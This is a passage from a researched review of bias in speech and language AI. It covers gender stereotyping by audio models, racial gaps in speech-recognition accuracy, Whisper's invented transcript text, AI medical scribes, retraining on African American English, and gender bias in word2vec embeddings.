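In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (March 2026), Holtermann, Bui and colleagues tested whether a voice alone can make a model apply gender stereotypes. They collected 1,370 recordings of everyday speech, some real and some synthetic. They paired each recording of a man with one of a woman of similar age and accent saying the same words. They played the recordings to eight audio language models and asked each model to describe the speaker by choosing from 12 pairs of adjectives, such as "logical" and "emotional", and 12 pairs of occupations, such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant".

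The team measured stereotyping with a log odds ratio:

ln [ (M₁ / F₁) / (M₂ / F₂) ]

M₁ and F₁ are the numbers of stereotypically male and stereotypically female terms the model chose for men, and M₂ and F₂ are the corresponding numbers for women. A result of 0 means the speaker's gender made no difference, and a positive result means the choices followed the stereotype. If a model chose the male term for 58% of men and 42% of women, the result would be about 0.65.

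Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest bias, at 0.63 for occupations and 0.34 for adjectives. Llama-Omni, Voxtral and MERaLiON-2 showed no significant bias, though not necessarily because they were designed to be fairer. Llama-Omni and Voxtral identified a speaker's gender correctly about half the time or less, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 99% of the time. The models that recognised gender better also stereotyped more. A model can hardly treat men's and women's voices differently if it cannot tell them apart, but there were too few models to prove that one causes the other.

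The team also gave models two recordings at once, a man and a woman saying the same words, and asked for a short profile of each speaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro's odds of using "authoritative" were almost ten times as high for men, and its odds of using "engaging" were about six times as high for women. Pairing the recordings probably exaggerates the difference, because the speaker's gender was one of the few contrasts between them.

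The first test is also artificial. Twelve seconds of everyday talk contain no real evidence about whether the speaker is a lawyer, but the models had to choose an answer. Holtermann and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up realism to isolate the effect of gender. Their results show that the models have these associations and can use them, but not how often they do so when a person asks for career advice or answers an interview question.

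### Whether the voice or the language model is responsible

Holtermann and colleagues argue that voice makes gender bias worse than it is in text. To test this, they gave the models written versions of the same speech with a typically male or female name in front. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the log odds ratio for occupations was 0.23 with names and 0.63 with voices. Voices had a stronger effect than names for nearly all the models, with OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio as an exception. But a name at the start of a text may be a weaker signal of gender than a voice that continues throughout the recording, so the comparison doesn't show that sound itself increases stereotyping.

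In *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (October 2026), Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues traced much of the problem to the language model. They asked eight models to choose between a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of a speaker's recorded words, then repeated the test with transcripts. The models stereotyped women and elderly people when given recordings, and much of this pattern remained with transcripts alone. Stating the speaker's gender or age in words made the stereotyping stronger.

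The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ambilduke's team measured how often a model chose the stereotypical option. Some models were slightly biased toward the options stereotypical for women even when nothing in the input indicated the speaker's gender, so a high score for female speakers may not be a response to their voices. Holtermann's team compared men and women who said the same words, which cancels out any such general bias. The remaining difference must come from the voice, although the models probably learned the stereotype it triggers from text.

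The choice of models may also explain part of the disagreement. Ambilduke's team did not test Gemini, which showed the strongest bias in the March study. Both studies tested Voxtral, and Holtermann's team found no significant bias in it.

People may also avoid voice assistants that draw conclusions about them. Holtermann and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans and found that 34% said they would use chatbots more if they could speak to them, but 44% said they would avoid a voice system that inferred attributes such as gender or ethnicity to shape its responses. Strong concern was five times as common among people who had never used a chatbot as among daily users. The respondents were predicting their own behavior, and they may act differently when offered a convenient product.

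The team altered the pitch of recordings as a possible fix and found that this changed how strongly the models stereotyped the speaker. This is good evidence that the models use pitch as one cue. Altering pitch is a limited remedy, though, because it disguises the speaker's gender without removing the stereotype from the model, and there is no reason to expect it to hide an accent.

An employer could instead give the scoring model only a transcript. This would follow the principle of giving a system access only to what it needs for its task, known as "least privilege", a term in the title of the paper by He and colleagues. The model could then no longer react to the sound of an applicant's voice, but any words the recogniser got wrong would still count against the applicant, as they did against the Black tutors.

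## Patients and voice-assistant users who are misheard

Voice-assistant users usually notice an error at once, because the assistant phones the wrong contact or plays the wrong song, whereas tutors and job applicants may never see the transcripts behind their scores. Researchers have therefore been able to ask voice-assistant users how errors affect them. The main studies in medicine have counted errors in transcripts but have not measured harm to patients.

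### A two-week diary study

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, had 30 African American users keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. One participant described an awkward conversation after Siri called the wrong person. Another said that a faulty message had "conveyed the opposite message" and wasted someone else's time. When errors occurred, 23 of the 30 felt frustrated and about half felt angry. Twenty-eight said they had changed their speech to be understood.

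These numbers do not measure how common such experiences are. The team, which included Google researchers, screened 1,865 people and chose only participants who had experienced errors and believed their way of speaking caused the errors. The study also had no comparison group, and a misdialled call would annoy many people of any race.

Even in this group, participants disagreed about the role of race. Only six said their race came to mind when errors occurred. Of the 28 people asked whether they had to change their speech because the technology did not understand their racial group, fifteen agreed and eight strongly disagreed. Most participants blamed the technology for errors, while five blamed the way they had spoken. These results contradict the claim in the paper's discussion that African Americans "attribute errors to their race rather than the system".

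### The same errors for Black and white users

In *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2023) report an experiment with the comparison group that the diary study lacked. Over Zoom, 54 Black and 54 white users of voice technology tried what they thought was a new assistant. A researcher was actually playing its replies from a script, so the errors did not depend on how participants spoke. Half the participants, chosen at random, got 5 wrong replies out of 14, and the other half got 1. When participants in the first group asked for "Hello" by Lionel Richie, for example, the assistant played "Hello" by Adele.

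Black participants who got more errors were more self-conscious than those who got fewer, reported less positive emotion and lower self-esteem, and had a lower opinion of the groups they belonged to. They rated the assistant 4.46 on average, compared with 5.30 among Black participants who got fewer errors. White participants rated it 5.06 with more errors and 4.77 with fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. More errors also lowered white participants' self-esteem, but by less.

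Wenzel and colleagues interpret the errors as microaggressions, small and often unintended slights that can remind people of stereotypes about their group. If other people often ask a Black user to repeat things, that user may experience the assistant's "I didn't understand what you said" as one more slight. If the result holds more widely, the remaining errors would still affect Black users more even after a company made its error rates equal.

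The difference between the two error rates was larger than most users would encounter. The team took the higher rate from the five-company test, which counted wrong words in interviews, but an assistant can often carry out a command despite getting a word wrong. They deliberately set the lower rate below what white users typically experience. Participants answered the questions immediately afterwards, so the experiment cannot show whether the effects last.

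An assistant might do less harm if it took the blame for mishearing a user. Wenzel and colleagues cite an experiment by Cuadra and colleagues in which users responded better to an assistant that admitted making a mistake than to one that said "Sorry, I didn't get that". The experiment did not examine race, so it is unclear whether admitting the mistake would help the people most affected.

Errors in subtitles can also lower people's ratings of both the speaker and the content, according to a study by Kadoma and colleagues cited in *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026). People whose speech is transcribed less accurately could therefore make a worse impression through no fault of their own.

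### Accommodation

Liang and Wassink asked 215 people in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson how they respond when voice technology fails. Most respondents were Black, Hispanic or Native American. Overall, 83% said they repeated themselves. Many said they changed their speech to suit the technology, which linguists call accommodation. In Atlanta, 58% said they modified their speech or code-switched, meaning they changed to another variety of English. At the other three sites, where the survey listed more detailed options, 73% said they spoke louder, 71% slowed down and 60% changed their words.

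Some participants found this demeaning. One on the Gulf Coast said, "I put on my white voice when I use it." An Atlanta participant said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language."

The survey had no comparison group of mainstream English speakers, who presumably also repeat themselves and speak louder when an assistant fails. Speakers also do not always change dialect when they adjust their speech. Mengesha and colleagues cite earlier research in which speakers lengthened their vowels after an error, which is not a feature of any regional dialect.

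Half the participants chose "stop using technology" as one of their responses to failure. Liang and Wassink interpret this as giving up speech recognition completely. But everyone in the sample reported using voice technology regularly, so many who chose that response probably meant giving up on a particular attempt or device.

Accommodation can hide errors from the companies that make voice assistants. If a user expects ordinary speech to fail and switches to a careful voice, the company's data will show only a successful command. Suppose an assistant fails on 30% of a person's commands in ordinary speech and 10% in careful speech. If the person uses the careful voice for 80 commands out of 100, the company will see about 14 failures instead of 30. People who stop using the assistant no longer produce any data, which further lowers the average error rate. A company that trains its next recogniser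 on these recordings will also have too little of the speech that causes the most trouble.

A company can still see some of the problem by counting how often users repeat a command right after a failure. Liang and Wassink describe the effort of accommodation as invisible to developers, but they did not have a company's usage data, and the diary study did not compare participants' accounts with such data. It is therefore unknown how many errors accommodation hides.

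Developers could avoid the problem by recording people's ordinary speech separately. Three quarters of Liang and Wassink's participants were willing to provide voice samples for this purpose. One of them, who had felt "embarrassed, sad, and defeated" by errors, wanted to be paid.

### Patients talking to home-care nurses

A patient who is talking to a nurse is unlikely to adjust to a recogniser in the background, because it gives no sign that it has made an error. For *Decoding disparities* (2024), Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues recorded nurses' home visits in New York City, with a separate microphone for each person. They recruited 35 Black and white patients but calculated error rates from the speech of only ten, five Black and five white, who had the longest conversations with little background noise.

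| Recogniser | Median WER, Black patients | Median WER, white patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, general service | 50% | 33% | 17 points |
| Amazon, medical service | 54% | 37% | 17 points |
| Whisper large-v3 | 75% | 72% | 3 points |

The gap for Whisper could easily be due to chance (p = 0.66). The team left a fourth recogniser, Wav2Vec 2.0, out of the racial comparison because its transcripts were so poor, with a median word error rate of 91%.

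Using the same equipment for everyone avoids the main objection to the five-company test. Utterance length probably does not explain the gap either, since both groups averaged about 13 words. But the significance tests appear to treat the 860 utterances as independent, although they came from only ten people. One or two patients who were hard to understand could account for much of the difference.

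The recognisers also had to identify who was speaking. The general Amazon service averaged a WER of 86% on utterances of fewer than five words, mainly because it assigned correctly recognised words to the wrong person. Part of the racial gap could come from this step, for example if some patients and nurses talked over each other more.

Error rates on medical names were higher for white patients, contrary to the overall pattern. The patients used 21 such names, including "Tylenol" and "Xanax". Amazon's general service missed 13 and its medical service missed 10. Twenty-one names are too few to show that either service handles them better for Black patients.

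Other errors could affect software that analyses what patients say. Zolnoori and colleagues compared the human and machine transcripts using a program that counts words in categories such as emotion. The transcripts from Amazon's general service had too many emotional words and too few negations such as "not", and both errors were larger for Black patients. The team wants to use recordings to help predict which patients are at risk, but it did not test whether these errors would change the predictions. Researchers in the tutoring study did test for such an effect, by running their classifier on both kinds of transcript.

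### Text that Whisper invented

Recognisers can also output fluent sentences that nobody said, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran Whisper on 13,140 short recordings of 437 Americans, some with aphasia and some without a speech impairment. In spring 2023, Whisper's transcripts of 187 recordings (1.4%) contained invented text. One person said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller".

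The team judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text potentially harmful because they contained violence, false facts about people or false claims of authority, such as made-up web addresses. Some described injuries or disabilities that nobody had mentioned, which could be dangerous in a medical record. The true rate is probably higher than 1.4%, because the team looked for invented text only in recordings that Whisper transcribed differently the second time.

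Whisper invented text for 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings of other speakers. People with aphasia spoke more slowly and their recordings were about twice as long, so which group has the higher rate depends on the unit used. The team's figures work out to about 1.4 cases per thousand words spoken for people with aphasia and 0.8 for the others, but about 4 and 5.6, respectively, per hour of recording.

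Long pauses are a likely cause of the invented text. Recordings with a larger share of silence or background noise were more likely to produce it, and this share averaged 41% for people with aphasia and 15% for other speakers. After adjustment for pauses, number of words and personal characteristics, the remaining effect of aphasia was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that very old people and non-native speakers could face the same problem, but did not test this.

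The team found no significant effect of race or gender on the odds of getting invented text, but the estimate for gender is much more precise. Women's odds were 0.98 times men's, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.4. African American speakers' odds were 0.88 times white speakers', but only 27 of the 437 speakers were African American, and the interval of about 0.35 to 2.2 is too wide to rule out a large racial difference in either direction.

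Schellmann (2024), who co-wrote the paper, also reported on the problem for the Associated Press, contrasting it with OpenAI's claim that Whisper approached human accuracy. By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced invented text.

Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable invented text when they ran the 187 recordings through five other companies' services, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The test was lenient on the other services because the team had chosen recordings on which Whisper had failed.

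Recognisers from other developers have since shown the same weakness. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and two other recent systems output text for 25% to 29% of recordings that contained only noise. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), Whisper large-v3 did so for 87% of another set of recordings without speech. Adjusting the model's internal vectors reduced this to 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. These rates are much higher than 1.4% because the recordings contained nothing to transcribe, so they do not show how often a patient's transcript contains invented text.

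### AI medical scribes

An AI medical scribe transcribes a consultation and uses a language model to draft the clinician's notes. The language model could use the context to correct an obvious transcription mistake, or it could turn the mistake into a plausible statement that the clinician has no reason to question.

*Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (2026), a review of research on clinical documentation, concludes that speech recognition is not accurate enough to use unsupervised. It cites an evaluation in which speech-recognition notes had a word error rate of 7.4%, compared with 0.4% for professional transcription. Many of the errors were medically important, such as wrong drug names or measurements.

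There is much less evidence about differences between groups of patients. *Beyond Time Saved* (2026), an article on scribes for nurses, criticises scribe studies for mentioning unequal accuracy as a caveat instead of measuring it. Both this article and a broader review, *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* (2026), rely on the New York home-care study for evidence from patients, so an important part of the case for concern in 2026 comes from ten patients. *Beyond Time Saved* also states that all four recognisers did significantly worse for Black patients, although Whisper's gap was not significant and Wav2Vec was not part of the comparison.

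Teleki and colleagues write that hospitals also want scribes to use correct medical terminology and integrate easily with patient records, citing *Listening to Users When Auditing Medical AI Scribes*, a 2026 perspective by Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues. Judging scribes by these standards would not reveal whether they wrote worse notes for some groups of patients.

Neither the home-care study nor *Careless Whisper* links a transcription gap to a worse clinical outcome. Zolnoori and colleagues warn of misdiagnosis and medication errors, but they did not follow the patients' treatment. The recordings in *Careless Whisper* came from research interviews, so no clinician relied on Whisper's transcripts. Researchers could begin to test for harm by giving clinicians either a human or a machine transcript of the same visit and comparing the treatment they recommend for Black and white patients.

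## Retraining recognisers on African American English

Training recognisers on more African American English (AAE) is an obvious remedy for unequal error rates, but companies have had trouble finding enough of it. Heldreth (2023), in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*, reports that recordings from Google's own products rarely contain natural AAE, because many Black users have learned to avoid it when they talk to a device. Howard University and Google responded by recording new speech. Other teams at Google and Amazon have searched their existing recordings for speakers whose speech their recognisers transcribed poorly.

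### New recordings from 32 states

Howard, a historically Black university in Washington, DC, announced Project Elevate Black Voices with Google in September 2023. Under the plan that Heldreth describes, Google would pay for the project, provide the recording technology, and study what users needed. Howard would recruit the speakers, manage the transcription companies, and keep the data.

The team held events in several cities, where local Black panellists discussed Black culture, technology and AI. Lucretia Williams, who led the project at Howard, wanted people to feel able to ask uncomfortable questions about data privacy. At the end of each event, the team invited the audience to sign up for three weeks of audio collection. Companies had previously bought such recordings through outside vendors, and Heldreth writes that these vendors did not always know the culture.

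The project produced the Howard African American English Dataset 1.0, which contains about 600 hours of speech from 32 states. WTOP covered the project in *Speech recognition programs don’t get everything right, especially if you’re Black* in June 2025, the month the dataset was released. Six hundred hours is less than 0.1% of the audio OpenAI used to train the first Whisper, but the experiment with tutors' speech showed that fine-tuning needs much less audio than training from scratch.

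Howard University's announcement does not include the number of speakers. The number may not matter much for training, but anyone who wants to test a recogniser on different regions or age groups will need it.

The recordings also need accurate transcripts. If a transcriber who does not know habitual "be" hears "I be in my office" and writes "I'll be in my office", the recogniser will learn to make the same mistake. David Green, an AAE expert at Howard, told Heldreth that guides to the differences in Black speech would be important. In Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025), Williams says her quotes in interviews were sometimes slightly wrong, with an "-ed" missing from a word, for example, and blames transcription software.

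Neither Heldreth's post nor Howard's announcement reports how much the recordings improve a recogniser. In October 2026, *Howard University And Google Are Teaching AI To Understand Black Voices* (Hill, 2026) still described the partners as improving speech recognition for Black users. Google's recognisers have become accurate overall. Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, released in August 2026, had a word error rate (WER) of 2.6% on a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, according to the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. (2026). But an overall score doesn't measure how well the model transcribes AAE or whether the Howard recordings contributed to its accuracy. Establishing both would require comparing the same model trained with and without the recordings, on AAE speakers from another collection.

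### Finding African American English in voice searches

In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification* (2023), Garg, Huo and colleagues tried to improve recognition without making new recordings. They wanted to find the voice searches in African American English (AAE) among those Google had stored, roughly 470 million judging by the paper's percentages. Nobody had transcribed these searches or labelled them by dialect.

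They first trained a dialect classifier. A large network, already trained on YouTube audio in many languages, converted each clip into a series of vectors. The program averaged these vectors, and a small two-layer network turned the average into a score between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning AAE. The examples of AAE were about 20 hours of CORAAL interviews and 23 hours from YouTube. The counterexamples came from American recordings in Common Voice and 18 hours of mainstream American English on YouTube. The team cut the long recordings into pieces of 5 to 20 seconds to make them more like voice searches.

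Next, the team ran the classifier on searches from southern regions where AAE is common and from the 70 largest metropolitan areas (the two groups overlap). They kept the 8.4 million clips, or 1.8% of the store, that scored at least 0.7. Paying people to transcribe these would have been impractical, so a larger "teacher" recogniser transcribed them, and the team fine-tuned a smaller recogniser on the results.

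To measure the gap between AAE and mainstream American English (MAE), Garg and colleagues used a ratio they call disparity:

(WER for AAE − WER for MAE) / WER for MAE

People, not the teacher, transcribed the test clips.

| Test | WER for MAE, before → after | WER for AAE, before → after | Disparity, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE from the South, MAE from other regions | 5.2% → 5.2% | 6.5% → 6.0% | 25.0% → 15.4% |
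| Both from the 70 largest metropolitan areas | 4.3% → 4.4% | 6.6% → 6.4% | 53.5% → 45.4% |
| Identical two- and three-word phrases | 1.2% → 1.3% | 2.1% → 1.8% | 75.0% → 38.5% |

The paper's main result comes from the first row. In relative terms, the error rate for AAE fell by 7.7% and the disparity by 38.9% (the abstract gives 38.5%). In absolute terms, the recogniser made one fewer error in every 200 words of AAE, and the disparity shrank from 1.3 percentage points to 0.8. In the metropolitan test, the disparity fell by only 15.1%.

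The third row suggests that the recogniser got better at matching sounds, not just at predicting words, because the phrases were the same in both groups. Some of the 48.7% drop in disparity comes from slightly worse results for mainstream speech. If the error rate for that speech had stayed at 1.2%, the disparity would have fallen by about a third.

The comparison of training data has a similar problem. When the team fine-tuned the recogniser only on the southern clips, the disparity on the first test fell further, to 10.9%. Garg and colleagues take this as a sign that location helps to select good data. But compared with training on all the clips, WER rose from 6.0% to 6.1% for AAE and from 5.2% to 5.5% for mainstream speech. A company that picked the model with the lowest disparity would therefore have given both groups a worse recogniser.

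The more serious weakness is that the classifier chose the test clips as well as the training clips. If it overlooks some kinds of AAE, they are missing from both, and the test would not show that the recogniser still handles them badly. The classifier found 94.7% of the AAE clips in a check on 100 searches with human dialect labels, but only 37.1% on a set of 200 and 30.6% on a fuller set. The paper does not explain the difference. Garg and colleagues name testing on independently chosen speech as a next step.

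They also estimate that over 30 million people, about 9% of the American population, use AAE daily, but the selected clips were 1.8% of the searches. The regional filter removed some AAE speakers and the classifier probably missed others, but many may not have used AAE with their phones. Heldreth gives this as a reason for the Howard project, saying that dialect classifiers had helped but code-switching left too little AAE in the data for them to find.

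### Sorting users by ZIP code and by voice

Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues at Amazon (2022) looked for the users whom a commercial voice assistant's recogniser served worst, rather than starting from a dialect. *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* compares two ways of finding them.

One method used ZIP codes estimated from each device's location. The team used census data to find, for each demographic category, the ZIP codes where that category made up at least 75% of residents. They then measured the recogniser's confidence in its transcripts from those ZIP codes, which roughly indicates accuracy without human transcription. The category with the largest gap covered 431 of about 41,700 ZIP codes and 0.8% of the data. WER there was 41.7% higher than elsewhere in relative terms. The paper does not name the category, so the result cannot be read as a finding about Black neighbourhoods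 or AAE.

The other method used no demographic data. A network converted the wake word, which users say to activate the assistant, into a vector representing the sound of the voice. The team averaged the vectors for each speaker, then used k-means, which groups similar vectors, to sort the speakers into 50 clusters. They ranked the clusters by the recogniser's average confidence and selected the lowest tenth. The speakers in these clusters made up 10% of the population, and their WER was 65% higher than everyone else's.

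Dheram and colleagues conclude that grouping speakers by voice finds larger gaps in larger groups than grouping them by ZIP code. But the group's size follows mostly from the decision to take the lowest tenth of clusters, and a large gap is unsurprising when the clusters are ranked by a score that tracks errors. The two methods also used different datasets. The comparison does show that many badly served users live outside the ZIP codes that census data would flag. Nobody had analysed who these users were. They could be dialect speakers, children, older people or people with a speech impairment.

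The team then tried two ways to reduce the gap, using only the ZIP-code group. It oversampled the group, raising its share of the training data from its natural 0.8% to 9%, again with transcripts from a teacher recogniser. It also gave the recogniser two extra numbers along with the audio, indicating whether the user belonged to the badly served group, so that the recogniser could adjust.

| Training | Relative gap in WER | Change in WER, badly served ZIP codes | Change in WER, elsewhere |
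|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | – | – |
| Oversampling | 46.2% | −5.0% | +1.6% |
| Group label | 38.5% | −10.0% | +1.6% |
| Both | 40.0% | −9.0% | +1.6% |

The original gap is larger here than the 41.7% above because the team used a different, end-to-end recogniser. The paper gives no absolute error rates. If WER for everyone else had started at 10%, the badly served group's WER would have fallen from 15.6% to 14.1% with the group label, while everyone else's would have risen to about 10.2%.

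Oversampling did not improve the recogniser further once it had the group label. Dheram and colleagues suspected that ZIP codes were too crude, since neighbours do not all speak alike. To check, they trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by sound, and it placed only 40% of the oversampled clips in the badly served group. Most of the extra training data may therefore have come from people outside that group. Partly for that reason, Google's team, which cites this work, combined location with a dialect classifier.

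Amazon's transcribers also found the badly served group harder to understand. When three people transcribed the same utterance independently, all three disagreed 26.2% of the time for the flagged ZIP codes and 16.9% elsewhere. Some of the measured gap could therefore come from errors in the reference transcripts. A company also can't fix the problem just by sending more recordings to its usual transcribers, which supports Howard's decision to involve experts in the dialect.

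### Whether the gains reach other speakers

AAE differs between regions and generations, and its slang keeps changing. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* warns that speech collections tend to miss much of this variation, and that a recogniser trained on them could create new inequalities among Black speakers unless developers keep updating it. A team could close the average gap between Black and white speakers by improving results in Washington and Atlanta while doing little for speakers in a town like Princeville.

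In one discouraging case, fine-tuning Whisper on part of CORAAL improved its performance on the rest, but it did far worse on a documentary about Princeville. Google's classifier may have a related limitation, since its CORAAL examples came from only three communities, though the YouTube clips presumably added some variety.

The Howard dataset covers 32 states, so it should do better on this point. But it averages less than 19 hours per state, and the announcement does not specify how evenly the hours are spread. The speakers volunteered after coming to events in cities, so rural and older speakers could be scarce. A developer could leave all the speakers from a few states out of the training data and measure WER on them afterwards. A lower WER for those speakers would be much better evidence that retraining works across regions than a lower WER on new clips from people in the training data.

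### Labelling people by how they speak

Volunteers for a recording project know what it is for, but the people whose searches Google's classifier scored had not told the company what dialect they spoke. Google anonymised the searches, but a score for AAE is also a rough guess at the speaker's race, and it is wrong for Black people who do not speak AAE and for people of other races who do. Holtermann and colleagues found in their survey that many people dislike this kind of inference.

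The methods differ in how long a company needs the label. Google used its scores to choose training and test data, and the finished recogniser works without them. Amazon's group label was the more effective of its two remedies, but the recogniser needs it every time someone speaks, so the company would have to keep sorting customers by neighbourhood. Clustering by voice avoids racial categories, but it uses vectors of a kind that can also help identify individual speakers. Oversampling is somewhat less accurate but needs less information about each user, which seems a reasonable compromise for a product in people's homes, though others may disagree.

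Heldreth calls Google's privacy rules a "self-imposed, positive constraint" on collecting AAE from its products. These rules are another reason to ask people for recordings directly.

### Who controls the recordings

Howard University owns the dataset and decides who may license it. Google may already use the recordings to improve its products. At first, the only others with access are researchers and institutions at historically Black colleges and universities. Howard says it will consider other applicants later and give priority to those whose work fits the project's values.

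This arrangement gives a Black institution a say over data that companies would otherwise hold alone, although control by a university is not the same as control by the speakers. That say matters because the same recordings that help a phone understand someone could help an agency monitor calls, and Green told Heldreth that AAE is "not something people always want to share". But the arrangement also means that Google can train on the data while most of the researchers who might audit Google cannot test with it.

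Other collections are more open. CORAAL is free to download for non-commercial use, which made much of the evidence on racial gaps possible. Stanford PACS's *AAVE A Collection of AAVE* (2023) presents lyrics, books, social media posts and other texts that speakers of the dialect compiled and released for research. Such text could teach a language model that "she at the doctor" is a normal sentence, but not how the words sound. The collection's restriction to research may be hard to enforce because it carries the MIT License, a standard software licence that ordinarily permits commercial use.

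*Toward Responsible ASR* argues that communities should help govern speech technology throughout its development, and finds this largely neglected. Of the 44 publications it reviews, 31 come from machine learning and language processing and only 2 from linguistics. The Howard project gives people outside the company more authority than most projects do, though mainly over the data. Google still decides which model to release and how accurate it must be for AAE speakers.

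### What the companies have told researchers and investors

Since 2020, Google's staff have openly acknowledged the racial gap. Heldreth writes that outside studies and Google's own research found Black Americans often have a worse experience with speech recognition. Garg and colleagues cite the five-company test, which they say showed that Google's recogniser did about 1.6 times worse for Black users. Amazon's researchers reported a gap but did not say whom it affected.

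*Whose Risks Count?*, a November 2026 study of corporate disclosures, used language models to match AI incidents with the risks companies describe in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. When the five-company test came out in March 2020, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet (Google's parent) and IBM had named no harm from AI in their latest annual reports. Microsoft had warned in its August 2019 report that datasets might be insufficient or "contain biased information". None of the five companies mentioned unequal accuracy in its next quarterly report, filed between 28 April and 1 May 2020.

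This is weaker evidence of silence than it may seem. The study checked only the next filing, about five weeks after the finding, so it does not show that the companies never disclosed the risk later. It also required a close match among 24 types of risk, so Microsoft's warning about biased data did not count as a warning about unequal performance. It probably would have counted when the study, as a check, grouped risks into seven broader areas.

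The companies did not necessarily break any disclosure rule. They must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, but a higher error rate for some customers may cost a company of Amazon's size almost nothing. The study therefore does not count a missing disclosure as a violation.

Companies now disclose far more about AI in general. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that the filings didn't mention fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Alphabet's annual report of January 2024 lists discrimination among the risks of its AI work. But a hospital choosing a recogniser can't use such a sentence to estimate how many errors to expect for its Black patients. Published error rates for each dialect would give the hospital that information, and might also push the companies to improve. *Whose Risks Count?* cites an earlier case in which AI providers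 narrowed their error gaps after an outside audit made them public.

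## The gender stereotypes found in Google News word vectors

The best-known evidence of gender stereotypes in word embeddings comes from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016). The team, from Boston University and Microsoft Research, tested word2vec vectors that Google had trained on news articles and released publicly. One might have expected fewer stereotypes in these vectors because professional journalists write many news articles. Ben Schmidt had independently described gender bias in word embeddings in a 2015 blog post.

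Google's set has a vector of 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. According to the team's earlier workshop paper, *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2016), the news text contained about 100 billion words. For the main study, the team took the 50,000 most frequent entries and removed long entries and any with capital letters, digits or punctuation, which left 26,377. They scaled every vector to length 1, so the cosine of two words is the dot product of their vectors.

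### Occupations between "she" and "he"

Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a vector that points from "he" to "she". An occupation's cosine with this vector is positive if the occupation is more similar to "she", negative if it is more similar to "he", and zero if it is equally similar to both.

The table lists the ten occupations that Bolukbasi and colleagues found at each end, in the order they gave. The cosines come from *Word Bias*, an online course notebook that repeats the calculation on Google's vectors without first scaling them to length 1, so ranking by cosine gives a slightly different order.

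| Closest to "she" | Cosine | Closest to "he" | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| homemaker | 0.360 | maestro | −0.203 |
| nurse | 0.333 | skipper | −0.177 |
| receptionist | 0.329 | protege | −0.148 |
| librarian | 0.300 | philosopher | −0.155 |
| socialite | 0.310 | captain | −0.130 |
| hairdresser | 0.307 | architect | −0.151 |
| nanny | 0.287 | financier | −0.145 |
| bookkeeper | 0.264 | warrior | −0.120 |
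| stylist | 0.252 | broadcaster | −0.124 |
| housekeeper | 0.260 | magician | −0.110 |

The next two were "interior designer" and "guidance counselor" at one end, and "fighter pilot" and "boss" at the other. Some entries probably reflect what the news covers. "Skipper" and "captain", for example, often refer to players on men's sports teams.

The associations with "she" are stronger than those with "he". "Nurse" is strongly associated with "she", while "surgeon" is nearly neutral, with a cosine of −0.048.

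To check whether the positions matched people's stereotypes, the team asked ten American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to rate each occupation as stereotypically female, male or neutral. The ratings had a clear but moderate rank correlation with the positions (0.51). The positions agreed more closely (0.81) with those in vectors that another method, GloVe, had learned from web pages, so the pattern is not peculiar to word2vec or to news.

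The result also depends on the choice of "she" and "he" as the word pair. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) measured 320 professions with ten different pairs, including "her" and "his". The pairs agreed only moderately on whether a profession leaned female or male, with a kappa of 0.45 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Even "professor" could lean either way depending on the pair. Occupations with only a slight lean are presumably the most likely to switch, so "nurse" is a safer example than "boss".

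### Analogies by adding and subtracting vectors

Word2vec was already well known for solving analogies. To complete "man is to king as woman is to …", a program takes the vector for "king", subtracts "man" and adds "woman". It then searches for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result, and finds "queen". For "a is to b as c is to d", the program chooses the d that maximises

cos(d, b − a + c)

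The same arithmetic completes "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to …" with "Japan". It also completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to …" with "homemaker", as in the paper's title, and "father is to doctor as mother is to …" with "nurse".

A researcher can choose questions that are likely to produce a shocking answer. To limit this, Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote a program that starts from only "she" and "he" and finds the other two words itself. It gives each pair of words x and y the score

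S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

A pair scores high if the step from y to x is nearly parallel to the step from "he" to "she". The limit on distance keeps the two words related in meaning. Without it, the best partner for most words would be "her", because "her" is so feminine.

The team took the 150 highest-scoring pairs, using no "she" word twice, and had ten workers judge each one. They reported that workers considered 72 pairs appropriate and 29 stereotyped, leaving at least 49 that were neither, such as "practicality" and "durability". Here are some of the votes.

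| Pair ("she" word, "he" word) | Votes for "stereotype" | Votes for "appropriate" |
|---|---|---|
| midwife, doctor | 10 | 1 |
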